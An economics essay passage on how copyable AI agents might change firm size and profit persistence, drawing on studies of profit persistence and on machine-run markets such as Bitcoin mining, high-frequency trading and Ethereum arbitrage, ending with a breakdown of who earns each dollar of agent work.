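Copying would remove the advantage that better managers have in Lucas's theory. If anyone could run a copy of the best manager for $1 an hour, the same price as a copy of a worker, people would start firms until the manager's tenth of sales only just covered that dollar. Each firm would then sell $10 of work an hour and spend the other $9 on nine workers. A company could still own a thousand such teams, but its costs per team would be no lower than those of someone who owned one.

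The high pay of top executives would disappear for the same reason. In a model Gabaix describes, the best managers go to the largest companies, where a small difference in talent is worth the most. A manager who adds 0.1 percent to the value of a $1 trillion company each year is worth $1 billion a year to it. No company would pay that much if it could run a copy of that manager for $1 an hour.

It is less clear what would happen to an advantage that comes from experience. In a human firm, much of what is learned from experience is in people's heads and habits, so it spreads slowly even inside the firm. A firm of agents could share it among all its agents at once, but would keep the advantage only if rivals could not obtain the same model and records.

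Luttmer (2007), in *Selection, Growth, and the Size Distribution of Firms*, gives a reason to think that firm sizes reflect how easy imitation is. In Luttmer's model, firms improve by luck, the weakest close, and new firms imitate the survivors. A size distribution close to Zipf's law then implies that entry is expensive, imitation is difficult, or both. Because new firms start small, Luttmer concludes that imitation must be hard. A published AI model that anyone could run would make imitation much easier, so the theory would predict fewer very large operators among those who use it.

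Copying within a company has the opposite effect. Mukoyama (2022), in *Firm Growth through New Establishments*, finds that the falling cost of adding establishments, such as shops or plants, is among the main reasons US firms have come to operate more of them. A chain that has worked out how to run one good store can open hundreds. A company with a private model could do the same with agents without having to find premises or train staff, so it could grow until it ran out of customers or chips, or until coordination became too costly.

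Copying would also end the competition for workers that Axtell and Guerrero's model depends on, because one company can add a million copies without taking any from another. But customers would still be scarce, and if they preferred larger sellers as workers in the model prefer larger employers, the same mechanism could make a few sellers very large.

Luck would also still affect firms' sizes, since copying a firm's agents does not copy its contracts or its chip leases. Its effects might even be faster, because an operator with access to chips could grow a hundredfold in a day after winning a huge order, and shrink again when the order ended. The smallest viable business might be a single copy of an agent that runs for an hour. If other firms stayed the same size, Gabaix's formula would then give an exponent closer to 1, which means more very large firms. An economy of identical agents could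 therefore have a few enormous operators at any moment and different ones a year later.

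## How long high profits last in existing firms

Luck can make a firm very large but is less likely to keep it unusually profitable for decades. In *The Determinants of Persistent Profits*, Mueller (1983) tested whether US companies' profits behave as the theory of free entry predicts. New products and good luck keep putting some firms ahead, so profit rates are never all equal at once. But as competitors enter and loss-making firms leave, each firm's rate should drift back toward a common level. Mueller called this the competitive environment hypothesis.

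Mueller took 602 large companies with records from 1950 to 1972, ranked them by their profits in the first three years and split them into six groups. He then fitted a curve to each company's profits to estimate where they would level off. The top hundred companies fell from about 78 percent above the average profit rate in the first year to 37 percent above it in the tenth, but their curves level off at 32 percent above average. Profits were rising in a third of these companies. The curves for the bottom hundred level off at 23 percent below average, and the groups in between kept their original order.

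### The part that fades and the part that stays

Most later studies use a simple equation, to which they add a random shock each year:

this year's deviation = constant + λ × last year's deviation

A firm's deviation is the gap between its profit rate and the norm, as a percentage of the norm. If the norm is 6 percent a year on assets and a firm earns 9 percent, its deviation is 50 percent.

Lambda (λ) measures how slowly an unusual profit fades. Fading stops when the deviation reaches constant / (1 − λ), because at that level the equation gives the same deviation every year. Suppose the constant is 20 and λ is 0.5. A firm that starts 100 percent above the norm is 70 percent above it a year later, then 55 percent, and settles at 40 percent. If the constant is zero, the same firm goes from 100 to 50 to 25 and ends up at the norm. Because λ is 0.5 in both cases, we can't tell from λ alone whether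 part of the profit never fades.

In *Profit Persistence in the "Very" Long Run*, Gschwandtner (2004) estimated both measures for 1950 to 1999. The sample contains 85 large US manufacturers that survived the whole period and 72 that disappeared during it, mostly through mergers. Profit is after tax and divided by total assets, and the norm is the median of a much larger set of companies. Unusual profits faded quickly. Mean λ was 0.34 for the survivors. For the firms that exited, the text gives 0.19, but the figures in the paper's main table average 0.23.

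| Firms, by profit in their first three years | Survivors: start | Survivors: long run | Exiters: start | Exiters: long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top third | +47% | +35% | +45% | +9% |
| Middle third | +5% | +9% | −5% | −19% |
| Bottom third | −30% | −14% | −37% | −41% |

If the median firm earns 6 percent on its assets, the top surviving firms started at 8.8 percent and were heading toward 8.1 percent. At 8.1 percent, a firm with $1 billion of assets would earn about $21 million a year more than a median firm of the same size, with no foreseeable end to the difference.

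The table shows the results of running the equation forward with each group's average figures. High profits can fade quickly and still leave a large permanent part. The last row is an invented firm whose profits fade slowly but completely.

| Percent above the norm | Start | After 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 10 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top survivors (λ = 0.36) | 47 | 39 | 37 | 36 | 35 | 35 |
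| Top exiters (λ = 0.22) | 45 | 17 | 11 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Invented firm (λ = 0.9) | 47 | 42 | 38 | 34 | 16 | 0 |

The invented firm loses its whole advantage, while the top survivors lose only a quarter of theirs. Judged by the λ values alone, the invented firm would wrongly appear to have the best protection from competition.

These are group averages, and many individual firms did return to the norm. Of the 85 survivors, 22 had a long-run profit rate significantly above it, where chance alone would produce about two. Nine of the 72 exiters also had one, and buyers may have wanted those companies because they were so profitable. Gschwandtner also tested whether all the firms in each sample could be heading for one common profit rate, and firmly rejected this for both.

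### Does a lower λ mean more competition?

In a second paper, *Evolution of Profit Persistence in the US* (2004), Gschwandtner split the half-century into four overlapping periods of about twenty years, which let newer companies into the sample.

| Period | Mean λ | Top third: start | Top third: long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–72 | 0.22 | +39% | +15% |
| 1960–80 | 0.18 | +73% | +42% |
| 1970–90 | 0.02 | +95% | +43% |
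| 1980–99 | 0.04 | +106% | +70% |

Gschwandtner interprets the fall in λ as a sign that competition grew stronger after the US economy opened to imports. The last column suggests the opposite, because the long-run profits that the most profitable firms were heading for kept rising. Part of that rise may come from measuring profits relative to the median firm. If the median firm's return drops from 6 to 4 percent, a company that steadily earns 8 percent goes from 33 percent above the median to 100 percent above it.

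The estimate of λ is 0.34 over fifty years but no higher than 0.22 in any of the shorter periods. Two biases could explain the difference. Short records bias the estimate downward, by about 0.1 when the true value is 0.34 and there are twenty yearly figures. Long records can bias it upward if a firm's long-run profit level changes. For example, a company that earns high profits for 25 years and ordinary profits for the next 25 will appear to have one slowly fading advantage. The repeated finding that the groups do not converge therefore deserves more weight than the exact value of λ.

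Other researchers have mostly found the same. *Successful in the Long Run* (Hirsch 2018) pooled 36 papers and found moderate persistence on average. It also found publication bias toward results that show persistence and so contradict the model of perfect competition. The true average is therefore probably lower than the published one. Estimates also vary by country, period and statistical method, so no single figure for λ applies everywhere.

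The evidence is less clear on which firms keep their profits. In *Profits in the Long Run* (1986), Mueller found that companies with lasting high profits tend to have large market shares and products that differ from their rivals'. Crespo-Cuaresma and Gschwandtner found that profits persist more in concentrated industries, as one would expect if entry is hard there. But they were surprised to find that profits persist less in firms with large market shares.

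### The dispute over whether persistence has risen

Top firms may be keeping their profits for longer than they used to. Bennett (2020), in *Changes in persistence of performance over time*, gets a different answer with each of two measures.

One is λ, the link between a firm's profits in one year and the next. Bennett converts it into the time it takes for 95 percent of a deviation to fade, which is 2.8 years if λ is 0.34. He reports that the link was strongest in the mid-1980s, weakened until about 2000 and then recovered somewhat. By the end of his data it was again close to its mid-1990s lows.

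The other measure is rank friction, which Powell and Reinhardt (2010) developed in *Rank friction* to show how much a profit ranking changes. It adds up how many places each firm has moved, divides the total by the number expected from a random shuffle, and subtracts the result from 1. Randomly shuffling five firms moves them a total of eight places on average. If the top two swap and nobody else moves, the total is two and rank friction is 0.75. Bennett found that this measure has risen fairly steadily since the 1980s.

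Firms' profit rankings can become more stable even as their profits become less stable, if the gaps between firms widen. If the leading firm earns 12 percent and the next earns 10, a 3-point drop puts the leader in second place. If the leader earns 20 percent and the next firm still earns 10, the leader can drop 9 points and stay first.

Bennett's accounts of where the year-to-year link weakened differ somewhat. His plain-language summary places the change among the worst performers, while the slides for his talk *Persistent Dominance and Automation* (2020) place it among the best. According to the slides, the best firms kept their ranks anyway because the profits of the worst firms fell so far. If so, stable rankings are not a sign that leading firms have become better protected.

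Frank and Gao (2025), in *The Changing Structure of Corporate Profits*, find no rise in persistence among top firms. They sorted US public companies from 1971 to 2022 into fifths by profit and checked where each company was five years later. Of the companies that started in the top fifth:

| Five years later | 1971–2022 |
|---|---|
| Still in the top fifth | 33% |
| In a lower fifth | 38% |
| No longer in the sample | 30% |

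From 2000 onward, the share still in the top fifth was also 33 percent, and 32 percent had left the sample. Size lasts much longer than profit, since 70 percent of the largest fifth of firms by assets were still in that group after five years.

Bennett's rank measure covers only firms ranked in both years and registers every change in their order. Frank and Gao also count companies that disappear, but their measure misses moves within the top fifth, such as a fall from first to two-hundredth. Bennett compares each firm with others in its industry, whereas Frank and Gao deduct the cost of the firm's capital, which brings their measure closer to economic profit. A five-year window also filters out more of the short-term fluctuations.

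Both results can be true, and some of Frank and Gao's figures support the explanation in Bennett's slides. Over the whole period, the bottom fifth of companies lost 56 cents a year per dollar of assets, while the top fifth made 15 cents. From 2000 onward, the bottom fifth lost 90 cents and the top fifth made 16 cents. The gap grew because the bottom fifth's losses grew, which would make rankings more stable even if leaders were no safer than before. Frank and Gao also find that the number of firms entering the sample has dropped sharply since 2000, which could protect leaders in the future. They attribute the drop at least partly to the cost of going public, so new firms may be competing as private companies instead.

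According to Baaij, De Jong and Van Dalen (2008), Wiggins and Ruefli used a third method, sorting firms into performance groups, and found that periods of superior performance were getting shorter. Together, these studies do not show that leading firms keep high profits for longer than they did in the 1970s.

### Firms that disappeared

Mueller's 602 companies had all survived for 23 years, so they may have been better than average from the start. To see how much this mattered, Mueller traced the thousand largest manufacturers of 1950. By 1972, only 583 were still independent. Other companies had bought 384, and 19 had closed. He could not find out what happened to the other 14. Larger companies survived more often, with 84 percent of the top 200 surviving compared with 46 percent of the bottom 500.

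Gschwandtner's results suggest that leaving out companies that disappear makes high profits look more durable than they are, because the top exiters kept 9 percent while the top survivors kept 35 percent. But the 72 exiters were selected from more than 300. Gschwandtner dropped firms with less than ten years of data and firms whose profits were too unstable for the equation to project a long-run level, so neither sample includes a firm that made high profits for four years and then collapsed. Frank and Gao avoid most of this problem by treating disappearance as an outcome, although they can't tell what an acquired company would have earned on its own.

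### Profits that the accounts get wrong

All these studies rely on company accounts, which usually leave out assets that a firm developed itself, such as research, brands and software. Suppose a drug company has $500 million of factories and $500 million worth of knowledge from past research. It earns $100 million a year after paying for the research that keeps this knowledge current, so its true return is 10 percent. If the accounts list only the factories, its return appears to be 20 percent every year. If 10 percent is the normal return, the company makes no economic profit, but the equation would still give a large permanent part.

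Economists were already debating in the 1980s how far accounting data could be trusted to measure profits. Long and Ravenscraft defended the usefulness of the data in a 1983 paper. Mueller conceded that bookkeeping could explain some of his results, but argued that it could not explain all of them if lasting profits were correlated with market power. He later found that they were correlated with market share and distinctive products. This finding supports his argument less than it seems to, because companies with distinctive products are also the ones likely to have valuable brands and research missing from their accounts. Bennett reports that the growing importance of intangible capital does not explain the trends in persistence, but that finding concerns changes in persistence over time, not its level.

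Accounts can also hide lasting advantages. If a company earns $10 million a year more than its rivals and the normal return is 10 percent, a buyer might pay an extra $100 million for it. The buyer then records the $100 million as an asset, so the return on its assets looks normal even though the advantage still exists. The companies Mueller studied made many acquisitions, so his figures may miss some of these advantages.

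A third possibility is that high profits compensate for risk. Mueller found in an earlier study that the profits of persistently successful companies varied no more than those of other companies. Among the surviving firms in Gschwandtner's study, those with the highest long-run profits had, if anything, steadier profits, though that link disappeared after accounting for other characteristics. Because both comparisons rely on how much profits varied, they would miss a risk that never materialized.

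### Luck that looks like skill

Suppose 1,000 firms are equally good and luck alone determines which hundred are the most profitable each year. Over ten years, only one or two firms will be in the top hundred five times or more. But luck often lasts more than a year, as when a firm wins a long contract. If a firm in the top hundred has a 50 percent chance of being there again the next year, about 34 firms will be in it at least five times, and they will look better run than the others even though they were only luckier.

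*How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?* (Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed, 2012) compares the performance of US companies from 1965 to 2008 with a benchmark based on luck. In the benchmark, a firm's odds of reaching any rank next year depend only on its rank this year, and are the same for every firm at that rank. Real companies stayed near the top more often than the benchmark predicts, so luck does not explain all lasting success. But the benchmark also produced enough successes by luck alone to mislead many observers. If it predicts 34 outstanding firms and a researcher counts 50, the difference is evidence that something besides luck contributed, but the researcher cannot tell from the count which 16 firms benefited from it.

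An earlier version of the study shows how easily luck can be mistaken for lasting high performance. The blog post *Lucky or Good?* (2010) reports that the researchers examined 865 companies with at least 11 years of data and found 45 that had been in the top tenth five or more times. That is 5 percent, not far above the 3.4 percent that luck produced in the ten-year example, and companies with longer records have more chances to be lucky.

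*Sustained competitive advantage* examined 6,772 firms in 40 industries over 25 years. Only a very small minority performed much better than their competitors, and they very rarely did so for long. This is consistent with Gschwandtner, because a firm can stay 35 percent above the norm for decades without ever being among the best in its industry.

### What might change when rivals copy in days

The value of λ would not carry over to agents. It measures how much of an advantage is left after a year of human competitors noticing it, raising money, hiring staff and building something similar. Suppose an improvement initially brings in an extra $10 million a year, and 34 percent of the advantage remains after each round of imitation. If a round takes a year, the improvement earns about $15 million in total. If a round takes a week, it earns about $290,000, so spending $1 million to develop it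 would lose money.

Existing data show that the choice of time unit matters. *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (2026) measures how much net income persists from one quarter to the next in about 2,900 companies. The median λ is 0.28, or 0.34 after a correction for short records. If profits always faded at that rate, only about 1 percent of an unusual profit would be left after a year. Gschwandtner's survivors kept 34 percent over a year, so profits probably contain some parts that vanish within months, such as one-off gains, and others that last for years. In the quarterly data, about 62 percent of the variation in net income is between companies rather than within them over time, so companies also differ in lasting ways despite the fast fade, and some of them keep losing money.

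Profits can persist somewhat even in markets that move faster than manufacturing. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) tracked 1,088 accounts on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Accounts that made money one week had 2.63 times the odds of making money the next week, compared with accounts that had not. If the other accounts had a 50 percent chance, the winners would have a 72 percent chance. But the researchers picked these accounts because they seemed to belong to skilled traders, so profits may persist less in ordinary accounts.

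The permanent part of profits is more likely to carry over to competing AI agents, but only where its causes do too. Rivals failed for fifty years to copy whatever kept Gschwandtner's top survivors ahead. The ability to copy agents could remove an advantage in talent, but not one that came from a trusted brand or a scarce site. An advantage that would take two centuries to fade also looks permanent in fifty years of data, but it might not survive a few years of much faster competition.

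Owners of agents may also keep more of the gain from talent than employers do. Mueller points out that if a firm's profits come from an exceptional manager, competitors should bid up the manager's pay until the firm's profits fall to normal. An agent that is owned cannot leave for a better offer, so if only its owner has the model, the gain from its skill stays in the firm's profits.

Bennett's work on robots offers the closest parallel to AI agents that anyone can buy. He matched robot shipping records to US businesses and compared the leading firm in each market with those behind it. In his model, the further behind a firm is, the more it gains from cutting its costs and the more it spends on automation. The leader spends less as its advantage grows. Bennett concludes that this kind of automation reduces leaders' dominance of their markets, mainly where demand is not growing. Because the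 robots were for sale to everyone, the result is weak evidence about a leader with a private AI model.

Agents would at least supply data faster. One that reported profits weekly would produce fifty figures in about a year, as many as Gschwandtner had for each surviving firm. But a thousand copies of a trading agent that all make the same bet provide only one piece of evidence about its skill. Survivorship bias would also be harder to detect, because starting an agent and switching it off costs so little. If an operator launches 1,000 different agents, each with an even chance of making money in any month, about one will make money ten months in a row. The operator can then delete the others and advertise that one.

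## What happened in markets already run by competing machines

Machines have competed with one another for years in Bitcoin mining, high-frequency trading and arbitrage on the Ethereum blockchain. People write the programs and buy the hardware, but the work itself takes almost no human labor, so these markets resemble an economy of AI agents more closely than the manufacturers in the profit studies do.

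### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central bank. Its users share a record of all payments, and computers called miners extend that record in batches called blocks. To add a block, a miner must guess numbers until one passes a mathematical test. The first miner to succeed receives new coins plus the fees on the payments in the block.

About every two weeks, the Bitcoin software adjusts the difficulty of the test so that miners together find one block every ten minutes. Extra machines therefore produce no extra coins. Suppose a block is worth $100,000 and a machine costs $1 per ten minutes, including electricity and a share of its purchase price. With 50,000 machines, each earns $2 on average, half of it profit. This profit attracts more machines until there are 100,000 and each earns $1. If someone then invents a machine that guesses twice as fast at the same cost,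 the first buyers earn almost $2 per machine. Once everyone has one, each machine earns $1 again.

Prat and Walter (2018), in *An Equilibrium Model of the Market for Bitcoin Mining*, argue that mining comes very close to perfect competition. Anyone can order the hardware and download the software, and two machines find twice as many blocks as one. But since 2013, miners have mostly used chips that can do nothing else, so they can't recover their money if Bitcoin's price collapses. In the model, they buy machines only when revenue per unit of computing power reaches a ceiling that covers the hardware and electricity. The added machines make blocks harder to find, which pushes revenue back down. The ceiling also falls as hardware improves. Prat and Walter estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing power fell by 53 percent a year between October 2014 and March 2017, so a machine had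 to earn most of its money early.

The model used the dollar value of the block rewards and only two fitted numbers, the height of the ceiling and how fast it falls. It closely tracked the network's computing power for 913 days without being corrected during that time. The most convincing evidence comes from days when Bitcoin's price jumped by 30 percent or more. Revenue rose above the ceiling for a while because manufacturers couldn't deliver machines fast enough. It came back down when the new machines arrived, even though Bitcoin's price had not fallen.

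This evidence is indirect, since Prat and Walter inferred profits from how much computing power miners added, without seeing the miners' accounts. In the version published in 2021, they conclude that miners spent a significant share of their rewards on equipment and kept a limited income. *Elementary Bitcoin economics* (2022) estimates that the profit from running a machine dropped to around zero in the second half of 2022, and attributes the drop to miners who moved to Bitcoin after Ethereum changed its system. Bitcoin's price had also fallen sharply that year, which would have reduced profits.

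Individual miners can still make or lose money, because the entry condition in *Capital Costs Protect the Network* (2026) equates only expected revenue and expected cost. A miner who already owns machines when the coin's price doubles earns a large profit until more machines come online, while one who bought just before a crash takes a loss.

Cheap electricity is a more lasting advantage. According to *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* (2021), free entry makes miners' total spending equal the total reward if they all have the same costs, but more efficient miners keep a profit if costs differ. Suppose newcomers spend $1 for every dollar they earn, while one miner has a contract with a hydroelectric dam and spends 80 cents. That miner keeps 20 cents. If it assumes its rivals will stay the same size, it will grow to a fifth of the network. Beyond that point, each extra machine would take too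 much revenue from the machines it already runs. It would grow further if it expected rivals to switch off machines in response. When the contract ends, the dam's owner can raise the price and take the 20 cents.

### High-frequency trading

High-frequency traders are firms whose computers buy and sell securities within tiny fractions of a second. One way they make money is by racing to react to price changes. Suppose a firm is offering shares at $10.00 when the price of a related security rises, which makes the shares worth $10.01. The firm rushes to cancel its offer while others rush to accept it. The exchange handles messages one at a time in order of arrival, so a trader who comes second by a millionth of a second gets nothing.

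In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) blame this rule for the race. Using millisecond data, they show that prices that normally move together don't do so over very short intervals. Every trader can see the resulting gaps, so the fastest one profits from them. Competition makes firms spend more on speed without reducing the profit available. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, mentions a privately built cable from 2010 that cost $300 million. Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders and process them together, for example once a second. Being slightly faster would then rarely matter, and traders would have to compete on price.

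Suppose the prizes in one market add up to $60 million a year and a firm must spend $10 million a year to stay among the fastest. Six equally fast firms would break even, and a seventh would make all of them lose money. So a few firms could win every race without earning an economic profit.

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured the races directly. Most exchange data leave out failed orders, so they don't show who lost a race. The paper used 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including the failed attempts, for FTSE 350 shares over 43 trading days in 2015. Each share in the FTSE 100, the largest companies, had about one race per minute. The races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and made up about 20 percent of trading volume.

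Six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of all race wins and losses. Because the figure includes losses, these firms must often have raced one another. An average race was worth only about half of the smallest possible price change, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races are worth about $5 billion a year across stock markets worldwide. Firms pay for their speed out of that sum, so their profit is smaller. Other investors supply the money by trading at slightly worse prices, which cost them about $5 on a $100,000 trade.

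The fastest firms appear to keep their lead. In *Risk and return in high-frequency trading*, Baron, Brogaard and colleagues find that differences in relative speed account for large differences in trading performance. Another version of the study reports that concentration was high and did not decline over five years. New entrants were typically slower, earned less revenue and were more likely to leave. An early draft covered trading in a major US stock index future from August 2010 to August 2012. Chief Investment Officer's *High-Frequency Trading* reports that aggressive traders, who mostly accepted other traders' offers instead of posting their own, had the highest and most persistent returns for their risk.

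Baron and colleagues also found that firms performed better after they moved up the speed ranking by upgrading their colocation, the space they rent next to an exchange's computers. Such an upgrade need not change a firm's trading strategy, so this is good evidence that a higher speed rank itself earns money. It does not show how much profit remains, because the cost of the upgrade may use up much of the extra revenue.

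### Arbitrage programs on Ethereum

Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record like Bitcoin's. It also runs software, including exchanges where people swap digital tokens. Every 12 seconds, the system picks a validator at random to add the next block of transactions. Validators qualify by depositing some of Ethereum's currency. Most of them get finished blocks from specialists called builders, who choose which transactions to include and in what order.

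Suppose a token costs less on one of these exchanges than on another, and a program could make $50 by buying and selling it in the same block. Only the first program to trade gets the $50, so each program offers the block's builder a payment to put its trade first. The offers are sealed, and the highest wins. If ten identical programs have found the same price difference, one that offers $25 will almost certainly lose, so all of them have to offer close to $50.

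*Open vs. Sealed*, by Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues (2026), covers 2.2 million such trades from September 2024 to August 2025, worth $168.5 million before payments to builders. The last column below uses the totals from their second paper, *Imperfect Commitment in Maximal Extractable Value Auctions* (2026).

| Type of trade | Total gain | Share paid to builders, average trade | Share of all the money paid to builders |
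|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich: buy just before someone's purchase, sell just after it | $66.5 million | 95% | 87% |
| Backrun: trade just after someone else's transaction | $28.2 million | 76% | 65% |
| Arbitrage between exchanges on Ethereum | $52.6 million | 67% | 35% |
| Liquidation: close out a loan that lacks enough collateral | $21.2 million | 68% | 33% |

The sandwich figures fit the theory of free copying well. Anyone can see the purchases these programs exploit, and the technique is standard, so they bid away nearly all the profit. Liquidations and arbitrage require more specialized equipment or faster execution. The last two columns differ because an average counts a $3 trade as much as a $3 million one, and programs kept most of the money from some of the largest trades.

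An older set of 577,264 arbitrage trades, mostly from 2023, shows how much crowding matters. In *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets*, Sarenche and Liu (2026) compared programs that made many small trades with programs that made a few very profitable ones, ranking each group by total profit. Among the high-volume programs, the bottom 58 of 88 typically kept 1.3 percent of what they took in, while the top 11 typically kept 18 percent. Among the selective programs, even the bottom 48 of 74 typically kept 36 percent, and the top nine kept 71 percent. The selective group's figures are somewhat inflated because Sarenche and Liu picked programs with high profits per trade. The data also exclude failed attempts and the losses from them.

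A program has to show its trade to the builder, who could copy it and discard the original. Ethereum's rules don't prevent this. Adadurov and colleagues work out that a program should bid as much as the builder could make by copying its trade, so that the builder has no reason to copy it. If a trade is worth $100 and the builder could make $74 by copying it, the program bids $74 and keeps $26. They estimate that builders could have taken another $49.4 million by copying trades, but they did not test whether builders did so.

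### Programs that also trade outside Ethereum

Arbitrage between Ethereum and ordinary cryptocurrency exchanges is harder to enter. A trading program trades on Ethereum first and offsets the trade elsewhere seconds later, so its owner needs capital, fast connections and a tolerance for risk. Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* that 19 traders gained $233.8 million this way between August 2023 and March 2025. Kayle and Shen are the researchers' names for anonymous traders.

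| Trader | Gain | Paid to builders | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wintermute | $71.4 million | $47.1 million | $24.3 million | 34% |
| SCP | $71.1 million | $57.4 million | $13.7 million | 19% |
| Kayle | $28.3 million | $16.0 million | $12.3 million | 43% |
| Shen | $18.1 million | $6.3 million | $11.8 million | 65% |
| 15 others | $44.9 million | $16.9 million | $28.0 million | 62% |

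The top three traders made 73 percent of the gains over the whole period and about 90 percent by early 2025, when several smaller traders had given up. But the largest traders kept a smaller share of their gains than most of the others. One reason is that SCP is affiliated with the builder beaverbuild, and Wintermute with the builder rsync, so part of what each trader paid went to its own affiliate. In beaverbuild's blocks, SCP and beaverbuild together made $77.7 million, of which $66.7 million appeared as the builder's profit. All of these are upper estimates, because Wu and colleagues could not observe the trades outside Ethereum and ignored the effect of those trades on prices.

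### Who controls the order of transactions

In late 2022, no builder had more than 20 percent of the market. By September 2024, two builders, Titan and beaverbuild, had 87.7 percent (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms*, 2026). By December 2025, a newcomer, BuilderNet, had absorbed beaverbuild's share, but the market was still highly concentrated. Titan built about half of all blocks in May 2026, according to Sarenche and Liu.

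Zhang and colleagues explain why new builders struggle. Some traders send their transactions to only one or a few builders. The researchers identified 75 of these exclusive streams, which supplied 71 percent of builders' revenue from trading. A builder needs such streams to win blocks, but traders prefer builders that already win often. The researchers also find that exclusive streams helped Titan and beaverbuild gain their lead, but that the two later held their market shares without a steady income from those streams.

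The partnership between Kayle and Titan may have helped both grow. From June 2024, Kayle became one of the top traders while Titan's market share grew, and on days when Kayle sent more trades through Titan, Titan tended to win more blocks. Wu and colleagues also found that gains by Titan were followed by gains for Kayle. These correlations are consistent with each helping the other, but they don't rule out a common cause.

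Titan made about $92 million in builder profit between August 2023 and March 2025, more than any trader in the table, although it may have secretly returned some of this to its partners. But Titan, beaverbuild and rsync together paid most of the money they received to validators, about $826 million, and kept about $169 million. These totals include fees from ordinary users as well as payments from arbitrage programs.

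Validators thus received most of the money because one of them has the final say over each block. But the system picks that validator at random, and anyone with enough currency to deposit can become a validator. The income therefore goes to many owners, roughly in proportion to the capital they deposited.

### Do scarce positions earn more than copyable programs?

| | Easy to copy | Scarce | Concentration | Where the money goes |
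|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining | Software and standard machines | Cheap power, early delivery of better machines | Depends on how much miners' costs differ | Mostly equipment and electricity |
| High-frequency trading | The reason to trade | Being first | Six firms in over 80% of race wins and losses | The fastest firms, which must pay for speed |
| Arbitrage on Ethereum | Common trading programs | Rare opportunities, exclusive streams, control of ordering | Three traders with 73% of gains in one kind of arbitrage; one builder with about half of all blocks | Mostly validators, then builders and traders |

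A standard mining machine or sandwich program usually earns little more than its costs, while cheap power, speed and control over transaction ordering bring in more. Several cases don't fit this pattern.

In ordinary arbitrage between exchanges on Ethereum, programs kept about 65 percent of the money without any control over the order of transactions. Speed may explain part of this, but some programs probably find trades that others miss. Competitors can't easily copy such a program unless they know how it works. Adadurov and colleagues cite an experiment on another blockchain, Polygon, in which programs that learned to bid from past auctions could capture 49 percent of the available profits alongside existing competitors. Better software can therefore be worth a lot, at least until competitors have it too.

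Some firms also lost money on scarce positions. The builder Rsync had the support of Wintermute, one of the two largest traders, but Rsync's market share still fell below 5 percent by September 2024. Wintermute's profit margin recovered soon afterwards, which suggests that supporting Rsync had been costly. Another trader, labeled Graves, sent all its trades to Titan and paid about $350,000 to gain about $170,000, unless Titan privately returned some of the money. Traders who spread their business among builders generally kept a larger share of their gains than those tied to one. When several firms bid for the same position, the cost of winning and defending it can use up its value.

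Market rules also affect how much a small advantage is worth. Sarenche and Liu simulated a market in which one program has lower costs than its rivals and finds almost every opportunity. Under the current rule, where the highest bidder takes all, the rewards were almost as concentrated as if that program had received everything. Under their proposed rule, which shares part of the reward among programs that found the same trade, the rewards were about as spread out as if four programs had shared them equally. To discourage owners from submitting several copies of one program to collect several shares, the proposed rule destroys part of the reward when many programs qualify.

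### How far the comparison goes

People or companies own all of these programs and decide what to do with the profits. A trading program that makes $10 million for Wintermute keeps none of it, so these markets provide no evidence on whether agents would accumulate wealth if they could keep their earnings.

The programs also do very narrow tasks, and anyone can immediately check whether a block is valid or a trade made money. Clients can't judge bookkeeping or legal advice as quickly, so a seller with a good reputation might keep a margin that a sandwich program could not.

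The largest difference between these markets and the market for bookkeeping agents is that the prize here is fixed. Miners compete for a set number of coins, so doubling the number of machines makes the test twice as hard without producing more coins. Traders in a race compete for a price gap that exists whether two firms or twenty chase it. In the earlier bookkeeping example, by contrast, a price drop from $6 to $1 let customers buy 9,000 hours of work instead of 4,000. Free entry can push earnings down to costs in both mining and bookkeeping, but in mining the extra machines use up the profit, while in bookkeeping most of it would go to customers.

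## Who earns the profit in the market for AI models

Businesses already pay for AI agents to write software, keep books and answer customers. The operator that sells this work pays a developer to use its model, the developer rents computers from a cloud provider, and the cloud provider buys chips and electricity. These companies compete for customer spending that is growing very fast, unlike Bitcoin miners, who compete for a fixed prize. The companies' accounts show how much of that spending each one keeps.

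### One dollar of agent work

The best evidence on the middle of the chain comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which published its accounts in October 2026 because it plans to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports revenue of $16.286 billion in the first half of the year, so computing and infrastructure cost 55 cents per dollar of revenue. Answering customers' requests cost only $2.4 billion, or 15 cents per dollar, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Most of the other 40 cents presumably went to research and training new models.

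The figures for the other layers are from 2025. Bessemer Venture Partners, an investment firm, estimated in *The State of AI 2025* that the fastest-growing AI startups had an average gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers) of about 25 percent. Amazon's cloud business reported an operating margin of 35 percent on revenue of $33 billion for the third quarter. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, reported an operating margin of 63 percent on revenue of $57 billion for the quarter that ended in October.

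Most of a data center's cost is equipment. *The finances of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, with servers making up 60 percent of the total cost of ownership. If the upfront cost is spread over five years, operating expenses, including electricity, are about a tenth of the yearly cost.

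Put together, these figures give a rough path for a dollar that a customer pays an operator:

| | Receives | Spends | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | $1.00 | 75¢ on the model | 25¢, before paying its own staff |
| Model developer | 75¢ | 41¢ on computing, 37¢ on staff and everything else | −3¢ |
| Cloud provider | 41¢ | 16¢ on servers, up to 3¢ on electricity, 8¢ on other things | 14¢ |
| Chip designer | up to 16¢ | up to 6¢ | up to 10¢ |

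The electricity supplier takes in at most 3 cents, and that has to cover fuel and power plants. US regulators typically allow utilities a return of around 10 percent on their shareholders' money, although generators that sell at market prices can earn more when power is short.

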